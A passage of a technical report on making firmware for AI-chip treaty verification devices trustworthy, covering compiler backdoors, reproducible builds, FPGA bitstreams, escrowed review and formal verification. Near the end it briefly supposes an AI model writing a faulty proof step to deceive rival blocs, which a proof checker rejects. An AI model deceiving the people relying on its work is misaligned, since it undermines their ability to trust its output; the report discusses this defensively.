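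Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The malicious compiler also altered the disassembler, a tool for reading binaries, to hide the extra code.

A compiler like this could recognise the counter in version 13 and make it ignore certain jobs. The blocs can't avoid this by using different compilers, because their binaries would differ and the blocs would have to return to a functional comparison.

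### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to test the shared one. Let X be the shared compiler's binary, s the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a compiler that Bloc B trusts. Let c(s, T) be the result of compiling s with T.

1. Bloc B compiles s with X and checks that the result is identical to X. If it isn't, the compiler can't reproduce itself and the rest of the test won't work. A match at this stage doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a malicious X would have put it back.
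2. Bloc B compiles s with T. The new compiler, c(s, T), usually has different bytes from X because T generates different machine code. But if T is honest, the new compiler does what s tells it to do.
3. Bloc B compiles s again, this time with the new compiler, to get c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Bloc B compares this result with X.

If X has no hidden backdoor, X and the compiler from step 2 are two versions of the same program. They should produce the same output from the same source code, so the result of step 3 should be identical to X. If X does contain a backdoor, it will differ from the result of step 3, because neither s nor T put a backdoor into that result.

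T can be slow, and it can even be malicious as long as that doesn't affect these results. Bloc B doesn't have to persuade anyone else to trust T, because Bloc C can repeat the test with its own compiler. To evade detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in each of these compilers. Once X has passed, all three blocs can use it to build version 13 and compare hashes.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The proof assumes, among other things, that T compiles s correctly. A match shows only that X corresponds to its source code, so X will pass even if someone has written a backdoor into s. Attackers can also work outside the compiler, in the operating system or in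 the tools that assemble and load programs, so the blocs would have to test those too.

### Compilers built from a small seed

The second compiler also came from an earlier compiler, which might have been malicious. Bootstrapping avoids this by starting with a program small enough to check by hand. This seed might be a few hundred bytes that only convert typed digits into machine code. Engineers use it to build a simple assembler, then a very basic C compiler, and eventually a modern one. They can read the source code at each stage.

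Reproducible Builds (2026) describes pnut, a C compiler by Laurent Huberdeau. Starting from any standard Unix shell, pnut can build itself and another small compiler, TCC, from readable source code. A bloc that distrusted one shell could repeat the process in another and compare the results.

Bootstrapping removes the need to trust an unexplained compiler binary, but the operating system or processor that runs the seed could still interfere. Thompson warned that "a well-installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect". The blocs could reduce this risk by building on processors from different manufacturers. They would also have to read a lot of source code for the later compilers, although the seed itself is tiny.

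Ron and Monperrus propose avoiding rebuilds by running the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces the binary along with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler made it from particular source code. Bloc B could check the proof instead of recreating Bloc A's build environment. The proof would not reveal a backdoor in the compiler, so diverse double-compiling or bootstrapping would still be necessary.

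### How often builds match

Brotz suggests judging a comparison method by how often it accepts faithful output and how often it catches altered output. A hash comparison catches practically any difference between two files, but it raises false alarms when faithful builds don't match. These false alarms are much more common in some kinds of software than in others.

Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, has one of the longest records of testing for reproducibility. In its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In May 2026, Levsen put the figure at 97.2% for the upcoming release, code-named forky, on ordinary PC processors. Malka and colleagues rebuilt packages from Nix, while Nanni, Malka and colleagues studied F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps. Dietrich,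 Sun and colleagues examined packages from PyPI, the main Python registry, in *No Snake Oil* (2026). Solarin tested Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

| Software | What they rebuilt | Share identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky | Packages for ordinary PC processors | 97.2% |
| Nix | 709,816 package builds from 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91%, apart from a dip in 2020 |
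| F-Droid | 18,904 app versions that had matched when published | About 78% |
| PyPI | Popular releases, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker | Images from 2,000 GitHub projects, of which 56% could be built | 2.7% of those, or 21.3% after changes to the setup |

Much of the variation probably reflects how hard the maintainers have tried. Debian's contributors have fixed more than 4,300 reproducibility bugs, and Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that fail to reproduce can't enter the next release, nor can updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The team grants exceptions. Three blocs signing a single piece of firmware could be stricter and refuse to sign any build that doesn't match, though firmware has its own difficulties.

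The figures also depend on the test. Debian's 97.2% comes from rebuilding each package in the environment Debian recorded for it. A separate stress test deliberately varies the conditions, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky packages as passing it. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, argues that the ordinary rebuild matters more to users because it checks the binaries they receive. It matters more for a treaty for the same reason, but a stress test before release could help the blocs find problems before they start to suspect each other.

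A build that matches today may not match later. In the Nix study, a change to pip, a Python installation tool, reduced the share of reproducible Python packages to 6% in June 2020. In the F-Droid study, 17% of the apps no longer built, mostly because something they depended on had disappeared. If a fourth state joined the treaty in 2031 and wanted to check version 13, it would need the original compiler and libraries, so each bloc should keep its own copies.

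Some researchers accept less than an exact match. Dietrich and colleagues' tool uses rules to remove differences that shouldn't matter, then compares what is left. When the source code was equivalent, it classified 60.2% of the rebuilds from one rebuilding tool as equivalent, and 78.9% of those from the other. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) finds a similar approach promising. These tools could help the blocs investigate a mismatch, but they are a poor basis for a signature because the blocs would have to agree on which differences to ignore, and an attacker could try to hide code in those differences.

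### Errors in the source code

Matching hashes show that the binary came from the agreed source code through the agreed compiler, but not that the source code is correct. As Levsen points out, insecure software is still insecure when built reproducibly.

If all three blocs had rebuilt version 12 before signing it, their hashes could have matched, and all three binaries would still have contained the same faulty counter. The same would have been true if a programmer in Bloc A had put the fault there on purpose. To find it, somebody would have had to compare the source code with the treaty's requirements. That is another of Brotz's functional comparisons, and rebuilding can't make it exact.

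## Obstacles to reproducing chip and device firmware

Version 13 was an easy case, because Bloc A shared the source code and all three blocs could get the compiler. Commercial firmware rarely meets both conditions, and even developers who depend on attestation seldom offer builds that others can reproduce. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 applications for trusted execution environments, the protected areas inside processors that report a hash of their contents to remote users. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference hash or binary. The researchers compiled 25 of these and reproduced ten, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

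### Closed source and third-party code

NVIDIA's data centre GPUs contain a GPU system processor (GSP), a small processor that helps start and manage the rest of the chip. NVIDIA publishes source code for the Linux driver modules that run on the server but releases the GSP firmware only as a signed binary, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it.

AMD has published the source code of its SEV firmware, which protects customers' virtual machines, for one generation of server processors. AMD offers the code, which corresponds to version 1.55.25, for outsiders "to assess" and does not accept contributions. The code appears to be incomplete and does not seem to build as published. Reviewers can look for mistakes in it, but they can't confirm that the binary on their server was built from it.

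*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential tests of AI models, accepts that users have to trust the chip maker for this firmware. It argues that the risk is limited because every user gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one victim. That may reassure a customer who distrusts the operator, but Bloc B would distrust the chip maker's government. Firmware that is identical everywhere can still contain code that activates only in Bloc B's data centres.

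For a new device such as the guarantee processor, the blocs can refuse any component whose source code they can't read. Getting the source code for existing chips is harder, because the vendor may have licensed some of it from other companies and would need their permission to share it.

### Encrypted images

Intel encrypts its microcode updates, so outsiders can't read them or compare them with a build of their own. The secure boot requirements of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data centre hardware, also let makers encrypt firmware with a different key for each device. Two devices with the same firmware version would then hold files with different hashes.

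The blocs can keep encryption from interfering with reproducibility checks by signing the hash of the unencrypted binary. Each bloc rebuilds that binary and compares hashes as usual, and the binary is then encrypted for delivery. The device decrypts the file, hashes the result, checks the signatures against that hash and reports the same hash in attestation. Encryption would protect very little on a treaty device whose source code every rival already has, so leaving it out would be simpler.

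### Licensed compilers

Some firmware compiles only with a commercial compiler, and the compiler's licence may forbid sharing copies. Vendors also stop supporting old tools. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (Maló, 2026) describes two families of programmable chips whose only official design tool has not changed since 2013. Governments can also cut off access to tools. In May 2025 the United States began requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, but it dropped the requirement in July.

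A closed compiler also rules out Wheeler's diverse double-compiling test, which needs the compiler's source code. Bloc A could compile version 13 with an open-source compiler such as GCC, but the new binary would need fresh tests because firmware may depend on the exact speed or size of the code the old compiler produced.

### Signatures and device data inside the image

An outsider can't recreate a signature without the private key, so a builder must separate the signature from the firmware before comparing a signed file with a rebuilt one. 3mdeb's *Better UEFI Update Capsules for Open Source firmware* describes update files for PCs in which one signed container, or capsule, sits inside another. A builder can unpack both and compare the firmware image inside with their own. The image contains the public key for checking later updates, so a builder who compiled in a different key would get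 a different binary.

Serial numbers, calibration values and secret keys cause a similar problem because they differ between devices. Wilde and colleagues found that some applications contained secret material, which nobody outside the project could reproduce.

Engineers can put the serial number and signatures in their own region of the firmware, so that the blocs can compare everything else bit for bit. If version 13 fills 4 MB, for example, that region might be the last 4 KB. The blocs also have to make sure that the processor can't run anything in that region as code, and read the rest of the firmware to see how it uses the data. Otherwise somebody could hide a setting there that turns off the counter on selected devices.

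### Many processors on one board

An AI accelerator typically has several components with their own firmware, and Petrie and Aarne note that these components come from several manufacturers. If a board had twelve pieces of firmware and each had an independent 90% chance of matching when rebuilt, all twelve would match only about 28% of the time.

PCs have the same difficulty. coreboot is open-source firmware that starts a computer's main processor. On many Intel machines, the memory chip that holds coreboot also holds firmware for the Management Engine, a separate processor, and Intel supplies that firmware as a binary. Rebuilding coreboot therefore reproduces only part of the chip's contents. The Management Engine also uses the chip independently of the main processor, and 3mdeb warns that writing to the chip while it does so can leave the machine unable to start.

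The blocs could sign a list with one hash for each processor's firmware, and have the device measure every piece. It would be better still to isolate the guarantee processor so that faulty firmware elsewhere on the board can't change its count. The blocs would then have less firmware to rebuild.

### Code in the chip's masks

Factories print each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, and the start-up code in a mask ROM is part of the printed pattern. The source code for Caliptra's ROM is public, so Bloc B could compile it and calculate the hash. Bloc B would still need evidence that the finished chip contains the same code. A hash reported by the chip is weak evidence, because an altered ROM could report the expected value.

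Bloc B's engineers could compare their build with the design files before the factory makes the masks. Once the chips are made, they could read the ROM through a test port on sample chips, or open a few and look for the bits under a microscope.

### What outsiders can rebuild and run

| Firmware | Can an outsider rebuild the exact binary? | Can an outsider run a modified version? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX module | Yes, by following Intel's instructions | No, it needs Intel's signature |
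| AMD SEV firmware | Apparently not, because the published source has gaps | No, it needs AMD's signature |
| coreboot | The open part, with the same tools and settings, but not the vendors' binaries | Yes, unless fuses in the machine require the manufacturer's signature |
| OpenTitan | The source code and build files are public, so an outsider can attempt it | Yes on a development board, but a finished chip has a fixed ROM and requires accepted keys |
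| NVIDIA GSP firmware | No | No, it needs NVIDIA's signature |

The TDX module manages virtual machines isolated from the rest of a server's software. Intel's *TDX Module* says the company publishes the code so that people can review it and reproduce the official binary, and Intel does the same for the loader that installs the module. But Google (2023) reviewed TDX before its release and noted that the source omits low-level code such as microcode.

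A treaty device should let every bloc rebuild the firmware but stop any single bloc from installing its own version. The TDX module comes closest to this, except that Intel alone decides what may run.

### Programmable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. FPGAs suit treaty instruments because a small production run doesn't justify a custom chip. Producing the bitstream takes four steps:

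1. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language. For example, they might specify a counter that adds one at each tick of a clock.
2. A synthesis tool turns the description into a netlist, which lists basic parts and the connections between them. Most of the parts are lookup tables, which store an output for every combination of inputs, and flip-flops, which each store one bit.
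3. A second tool assigns each part to a place on the chip and chooses the wires between them.
4. A third tool writes the bitstream, which sets every table and switch.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering, explains that many FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it from a separate memory chip. An inspector can read that chip, but the host could replace its contents.

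FPGA vendors' tools are usually closed, and the bitstream format is undocumented. The tools also rearrange the circuit, which can change the bitstream without changing how the circuit behaves. Suppose a lookup table should output 1 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. It stores 0010, its outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. If the tool swaps the two input wires to make routing easier, the table has to store 0100 instead.

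Changes made by an FPGA vendor's tool can prevent software from confirming that two circuits are equivalent. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) made a 32-bit counter that blinked a light. The vendor's tool removed one unnecessary flip-flop, and a commercial checker could no longer match the result to the original.

Researchers have worked out parts of several bitstream formats by changing one design feature at a time and seeing which bits change. Open tools now cover the Lattice iCE40 and ECP5 and the Xilinx 7-series, among others. In November 2026 Maló added two older Xilinx families, the first of which alone took about 7,000 runs of the vendor's software. Given the same placed and routed design, the open tool and the vendor's software wrote the same bitstream, byte for byte. The open tool rejects any feature whose bits Maló has not measured.

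That match begins at step 4. Different tools make different choices in steps 2 and 3, so a build made with open tools from the original description won't match the vendor's. If the blocs chose a chip that open tools fully support, they could instead agree on one set of open tools and all build the bitstream with it. Maló ran a design on a real board without any Xilinx software.

Inspectors can check a bitstream that came from the vendor's tools by converting it back into a netlist and matching it part by part with the intended design. McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders did this in *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison*. They validated 42 designs, then made 100 deliberate changes to each, and their tool detected all 4,200. Another 13 designs failed because of faults or missing features in other software they relied on. The method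 also ignores circuits that connect to none of the design's inputs or outputs, such as one that only wastes power.

*Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) presents a commercial alternative that uses one program to compare the hardware description with the netlist and another to compare the netlist with the bitstream. Rivals would have to trust the suppliers of both programs or examine the programs.

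Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) studied the same problem for nuclear treaties. Their report *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017) focuses on authenticating equipment that the host provides. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) presents a related framework with four goals for the inspector: the design should do what the requirements specify and nothing more, no later step should add unwanted functions, the finished system should match the design, and nobody should alter the system during use.

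Sandia also tried practical tests. In *FPGA Authentication*, Hurd and Ott (2014) replaced neutron detectors and a radioactive source with a cheap computer that simulated their signals. They could move the simulated source along any path and check whether the FPGA responded correctly. These tests find ordinary faults, but a hidden circuit might activate only on one particular 64-bit signal. Trying every such signal at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

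A Sandia patent, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, describes adding a small checking circuit to the bitstream. The FPGA and an outside device each generate a sequence from a shared key, and the sequences match while the FPGA has its approved configuration. The inspector can monitor the FPGA this way without reading out the configuration. This could reveal a later substitution, but someone still has to establish that the approved bitstream does only what it is declared to do.

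### Reviewing source code that must stay secret

A vendor that won't publish its source code may still let inspectors read it in a closed room, on computers that stay on site. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment under British government oversight. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei's builds were not repeatable, so it couldn't be confident that the binaries in British networks were built from the code under review.

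Reviewers therefore need to build the binary in the room. They could bring a compiler they have already tested, compile the code they have read, and take away only the binary's hash. The vendor reveals very little this way, because a 256-bit hash is far too short to contain the source code. The reviewers can later compare the hash with that of the firmware on a real device.

A trusted execution environment could do the build instead. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a program inside the environment hashes the secret source code, compiles it and issues a signed statement linking the source hash to the binary's hash. *Kettle* (2026) describes a version in which the owner checks the protected machine before sending it any code over an encrypted connection. Reviewers who noted the source hash in the closed room could then connect the code they read to a binary they never received. But they would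 have to trust the processor's maker, which could be an American company whose firmware they were trying to check.

Under escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it under agreed conditions, such as an unexplained mismatch or the vendor's bankruptcy. The vendor should publish the deposit's hash at the start so it can't substitute a cleaner copy later. The escrow holder should also compile the deposit immediately, since a missing library might otherwise go unnoticed for years. Escrow helps settle disputes after an update, but it gives the blocs little basis for signing the update.

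Cloud companies face a milder version of the problem, because each wants assurance about firmware that its suppliers prefer to keep secret. According to Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to create a shared review programme, and AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a public report, for its MI300X AI chips. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or SAFE, works as follows:

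1. The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and they agree on what the review will cover.
2. The reviewer reads the ROM and firmware source code and looks for weaknesses, including hard-coded passwords and ways around secure boot. More demanding reviews also cover the boundaries between components and resistance to physical attacks.
3. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
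4. The reviewer signs a short public report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists any remaining vulnerabilities. The full report usually stays confidential.

Every production version of the firmware needs a review, and the reviewer of a later version concentrates on what has changed. Microsoft engaged NCC Group (2023) to review Caliptra under SAFE in August and September 2023. NCC Group's short public report covers both the ROM and the updatable firmware.

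A treaty would need stricter rules than the SAFE framework for firmware review. SAFE reviews have no pass or fail result, and the vendor decides whether to publish the report (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025, *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*). The framework also doesn't include a step for the reviewer to rebuild the binary, so the hash in the report identifies the firmware but doesn't prove that it was built from the reviewed code. For version 13, each bloc could appoint its own reviewer, require a rebuild and refuse to sign until it had the results.

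### Silicon that differs from its design

No build process can show that a chip's silicon matches its design. If a factory added a circuit that made the guarantee processor skip some additions, the approved firmware would run and its hash would be correct, but the count would be too low. This could happen even if all the source code were public and every bloc's build matched.

Checking the silicon means opening finished chips and comparing their layers with the design. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can examine only a sample. A circuit added through the masks would be in every chip, so opening a few would expose it if inspectors could recognise it among millions of transistors.

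## Small, open and formally verified firmware

Reproducible builds let each bloc confirm which source code produced version 13. Engineers still have to read that code, and a longer program takes more time to read and has more places to hide a flaw.

Trusted code is all the code that must be correct for anyone to believe a device's reports. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that programmers leave one to three bugs in every 1,000 lines. If version 13 had 50,000 lines of trusted code, it would contain 50 to 150 bugs, and a host might need only one to falsify its count. An engineer who reviewed 200 lines an hour would need about six weeks to read it. Each bloc would have to repeat the review because none would rely on a rival's reviewer. With 5,000 lines, the review would take less than a week, and the estimate would fall to 5 to 15 bugs.

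### A small core and replaceable checks

Petrie and Aarne favour a separate guarantee processor partly because it can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and its designers can publish everything without giving away the chip maker's trade secrets. The blocs can divide the firmware on that processor in a similar way. The signature check, the keys, the clock and the device's log of events should rarely need to change. The code that counts operations and recognises training runs will change often, because AI methods do. The first group can form a small fixed core, and the second can be a set of replaceable modules:

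1. The core checks the blocs' signatures on a counting module and records its hash.
2. It starts the module in a separate area of memory, with no access to the keys, the clock or the log.
3. The module watches the AI chip and passes a short result to the core, such as "3 × 10^25 operations".
4. The core adds the time and the module's hash, writes the result in the log and signs it.

An intruder who takes over the counting module can send the core a false count but can't steal the signing key or backdate a report. Once the blocs learn of the flaw, they can discard the reports that carry that module's hash and keep the rest. They still have to review the module, because they rely on it to count correctly.

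*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division for controlling AI systems, with a simple enforcement program and separately signed rules that policy experts can update. The program includes an interpreter that turns near-natural language into formal rules. In a treaty device, the interpreter would add to the code everyone has to trust.

Code written for one purpose can be much shorter than general-purpose code. Heiser compares two drivers for the same network controller. The Linux driver has 4,775 lines, while the one for LionsOS, a minimal operating system, has 569 and was written by a second-year student. Small pieces are also easier to prove correct, because the proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting one large module into ten equal ones would in theory cut the total effort to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic,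 because the separate specifications would probably add up to more than the original.

### Fixed rules in simple circuits

Some tasks are simple enough to move out of firmware altogether. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *VRASED*, designed an attestation system for very small devices. It stores a secret key that only the attestation program may read. A circuit beside the processor enforces this rule:

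G: {¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R ∧ (D ∈ KR) → reset}

G means "always". PC is the address of the instruction the processor is running, and CR is the memory that holds the attestation program. R means the processor is reading memory, D is the address it is reading, and KR is the memory that holds the key. If any program other than the attestation program tries to read the key, the circuit resets the device.

The circuit for this rule has only two states, "run" and "reset", so a program called a model checker can examine every situation the circuit could reach. It checked all of VRASED's circuit rules in about 0.3 seconds on a desktop computer. VRASED added about 587 lines of hardware description and made the processor about 6% larger. The work also exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART, whose designers had assumed that a processor turns off interrupts instantly. An attacker could have used the short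 delay to get the key.

A treaty device could use a similar circuit to protect its list of signers. If any code except the update component tried to write to the list, the device would reset. This would supply the hardware protection that Tolkachev's microcontroller lacked. However, nobody can patch a circuit, so it suits only rules that the blocs never expect to change.

### The case for and against open source

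Aarne and Petrie consider OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 promising models for a treaty device. They argue that companies rush to release new chips and buyers cannot easily judge security, so a patient, open review could produce a safer design. They add that such projects usually have limited resources, which governments and philanthropists could easily increase.

Anyone can also adapt an open design without asking its owner. Researchers at MIT and New York University changed two parts of OpenTitan's Ibex processor, which had not been designed with formal proofs in mind, and proved that a signing device based on the modified processor was secure. Bloc B could do the same with a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on some processors inside its GPUs. However, a rival gains little assurance from that without the code and the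 proof.

For firmware, publishing the source code looks better than keeping it secret, even though attackers can read it too and AI models are getting better at finding flaws in code. The most dangerous attackers under a treaty are the blocs themselves, and each of them has to read the code before signing the firmware. Keeping it from everyone else would hinder criminals and smaller states, but it would also prevent university researchers and countries that have no signature of their own from checking it.

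The argument for openness is weaker for the tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne observe that makers publish little about these enclosures, because attackers have more of an advantage in physical security than in cryptography. The blocs might reasonably share the enclosure's design with each other but not with the public.

### Weaknesses hidden in a published design

An open design can still contain a weakness that only its author knows about. Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard that people suspect the NSA of weakening, generates random numbers from two fixed constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a related secret number that lets them predict the output, and nobody else can tell from the constants whether they did.

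Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals work on the design together and justify every choice in detail. If an engineer can't explain why one option serves the device's purpose better than the alternatives, the other participants can reject that option.

Suppose Bloc A proposes that the counter sample the AI chip every 1,000 clock ticks. When Bloc B asks why, Bloc A might answer that fixed intervals are simpler. But a fixed interval would also help Bloc A if its engineers knew how to fit unrecorded work between samples. Random intervals would also work and would be harder to exploit, so the blocs choose those.

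This would take time, and a clever saboteur might offer an innocent reason for every choice. Aarne and Petrie think it matters most for the enclosure, because firmware and chip logic are easier to verify after they are designed.

### A proof of one function

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. Suppose a counter can hold numbers only up to 255, and beyond that it starts again from zero. If the total is 250 and the chip performs 10 more operations, a careless program would store 4. A better function stops at the maximum:

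```
add(total, n):
    if n > 255 - total: return 255
    return total + n
```

**Specification.** For every total and n from 0 to 255, the function returns the smaller of total + n and 255.

**Proof.** If n is greater than 255 − total, then total + n is greater than 255, and the function returns 255, as the specification requires. Otherwise, total + n is at most 255, so the counter doesn't start again from zero, and the function returns total + n, as the specification requires.

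In a machine check, an engineer writes both cases in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. If somebody deleted the "if" line, the checker would reject the first case.

A computer could test all 65,536 pairs of inputs to this function. With 64-bit inputs there would be about 3 × 10^38 pairs, far too many to test, but the proof would hardly change.

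### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It could separate the counting modules from the core of a guarantee processor. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, according to Heiser, not counting tools that later projects could reuse. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the effort at 22 person-years, which presumably includes more of that groundwork.

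The proof completed in 2009 shows that the C code does what the specification describes. Later proofs show that seL4 can enforce three security properties:

- **Confidentiality:** a program can't read data without permission.
- **Integrity:** a program can't change data without permission.
- **Availability:** a program can't stop another from using the resources it is entitled to.

The seL4 team also extended the proof to the binary. Automated tools show that the compiled code behaves like the C code as modelled in the proof, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. This check is a rigorous example of what Brotz calls a functional comparison, and an alternative to testing the compiler for a backdoor like Thompson's.

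Proofs must be updated when the code they cover changes. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. The project accepts a code change only after the proofs pass again. If the blocs adopted that rule, even a one-line repair to a verified core would need an updated proof before anyone signed it.

seL4's proofs still assume that the start-up code, a small amount of assembly code and the hardware are correct. As of March 2026, they also covered only systems that use a single processor core.

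### Verified attestation and signing devices

In *DICE⋆*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) verified the start-up code that derives a device's keys from its firmware. They wrote it in F⋆, a language that combines programs with proofs, and translated it into C. The first stage is 533 lines of F⋆, which become 205 lines of C. The next stage creates certificates, which is much more complicated, and its 24,241 lines of F⋆ become 5,051 lines of C.

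The proofs show that the C code follows the DICE standard, handles memory safely and doesn't put secrets in its output. The order in which it runs instructions and reads memory doesn't depend on the secrets, so an attacker can't learn them from those patterns. The verified code was no slower or larger than a handwritten version. But on the test chip, another 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly were unverified, and everyone has to trust them.

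*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) goes further with Knox, which covers the processor's circuits as well as its software. Knox compares a device with an emulator, a program that must imitate the device's output signals at every clock tick. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive the answers, but it has no access to the device's secrets. If it can always produce the same signals as the real device, those signals reveal nothing about the secrets beyond what the answers reveal. If the real device took ten ticks longer for some keys than for others, the emulator would have no way to match the delay, and the proof would fail.

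Knox could not handle public-key signatures, because the gap between their short mathematical definition and a working circuit was too large for its automated solver. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, which divides that gap into smaller steps. The researchers used Parfait to verify a signing device with 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description against a specification of about 40 lines. The final hardware check took 80 hours of computer time. Moving the same software to a different processor took two hours of an engineer's time and 10 new lines of proof, followed by another 100 hours of checking.

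| Project | What the proof covers | Effort | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (first proof) | 8,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines of proof, 11 person-years | Correct hardware and start-up code |
| DICE⋆ | 5,256 lines of C | 24,774 lines of F⋆, about 12 minutes of checking | 853 unverified lines, the C compiler, no induced hardware faults |
| VRASED | About 587 lines of added hardware description, plus a hashing program | 0.3 seconds to check the circuit | Seven assumptions about the processor and compiler, no physical attacks |
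| Knox (password token) | 2,950 lines of hardware description and 360 of software | A 10-line specification, apart from the password algorithm | Only digital signals on the device's wires |
| Parfait (signing device) | 13,500 lines of hardware description and 2,300 of software | About 800 lines of new proof, 80 hours of checking | The specification, a 100-line driver, the checking tools, no physical attacks |

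A proof like Parfait's would address the host's main fear. Bloc B could ask for proof that a guarantee processor's signals reveal nothing about a training run except the agreed statement. Firmware that hid pieces of a model in the padding or timing of its reports would fail.

Such a proof would be hard to obtain for the whole device. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. That takes far more computing power than Ibex has, and Athalye and colleagues say that verifying fast, complex processors will require new techniques. Their signing device also makes only 1.1 signatures a second, mostly because the verified compiler produces slow code. That is enough for a daily report but may be too slow if every result needs a signed receipt. The blocs could formally verify a small core on a simple processor and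 use ordinary review for the larger modules.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs take so much work to write that most developers haven't used them, but AI models can now write many of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, significantly more than earlier automated systems, and completed more of the multi-step proofs. Experts who worked with the system spent 71% less effort writing proofs on average.

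At that rate, 11 person-years would shrink to about three. The saving on a new device might be smaller, because seL4's engineers had already worked out which theorems to prove. But AI models have improved considerably since those tests in early 2026. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (2025) found that models did much better on small proofs than on large ones, which is another reason to keep the core small.

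Rivals can use these proofs without trusting the AI model that wrote them. If Bloc A's model writes a faulty step, whether by mistake or to deceive the other blocs, the proof checker rejects it. Blocs B and C can each run their own checker. AI-written proofs may be hard for people to follow, but this matters mainly to whoever has to update them later.

People still have to read the specification and the assumptions. The seL4 Foundation says that its proof's assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than the proof itself. A specification can also be too weak to be useful, even if the code provably meets it. Suppose an AI model proves only that the counter's total never decreases. A function that ignores every new operation and returns the old total would satisfy that specification, and the device would always report zero.

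A short specification makes this review much easier. For Parfait's signing device, the blocs would read about 40 lines of specification and 100 lines of driver instead of nearly 16,000 lines of software and hardware description. They would also have to read the definitions of the cryptographic functions the specification uses.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof about firmware depends on the processor carrying out each instruction correctly. A host that disturbs the voltage during a signature check can make a verified program accept a forged signature. seL4's guarantees also fail if somebody overclocks the processor, irradiates it, or reads the same memory so rapidly that nearby bits change. Tao and colleagues' proof covers neither deliberately induced faults nor attacks that read secrets with an electron microscope. These exclusions are reasonable for a cheap household device, but under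 a treaty the host may have a laboratory and years to attack the hardware.

Side channels are unintended signals, such as timing or power consumption, that reveal what a device is doing. Parfait's proofs cover timing, but not power, temperature or radio emissions. This gap mostly harms the monitor, because the device sits in the host's building, where the host can measure its power consumption for months to try to work out the key that signs its reports.

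A proof also doesn't make the underlying cryptography secure. DICE⋆ uses Ed25519 and Parfait's signing device uses P-256, which both rely on 256-bit elliptic curves that a treaty device should now avoid. In the EntrySign case, proving that AMD's processors calculated CMAC correctly would not have prevented the vulnerability, because AMD's mistake was to use CMAC with a published key.

Correct parts can also form an incorrect system, as Anjana Rajan warned in a keynote listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Version 12 missed operations when work moved between chips. Even if engineers had proved that each chip's counter met its specification, the total would still have been too low if neither specification covered the transfer.

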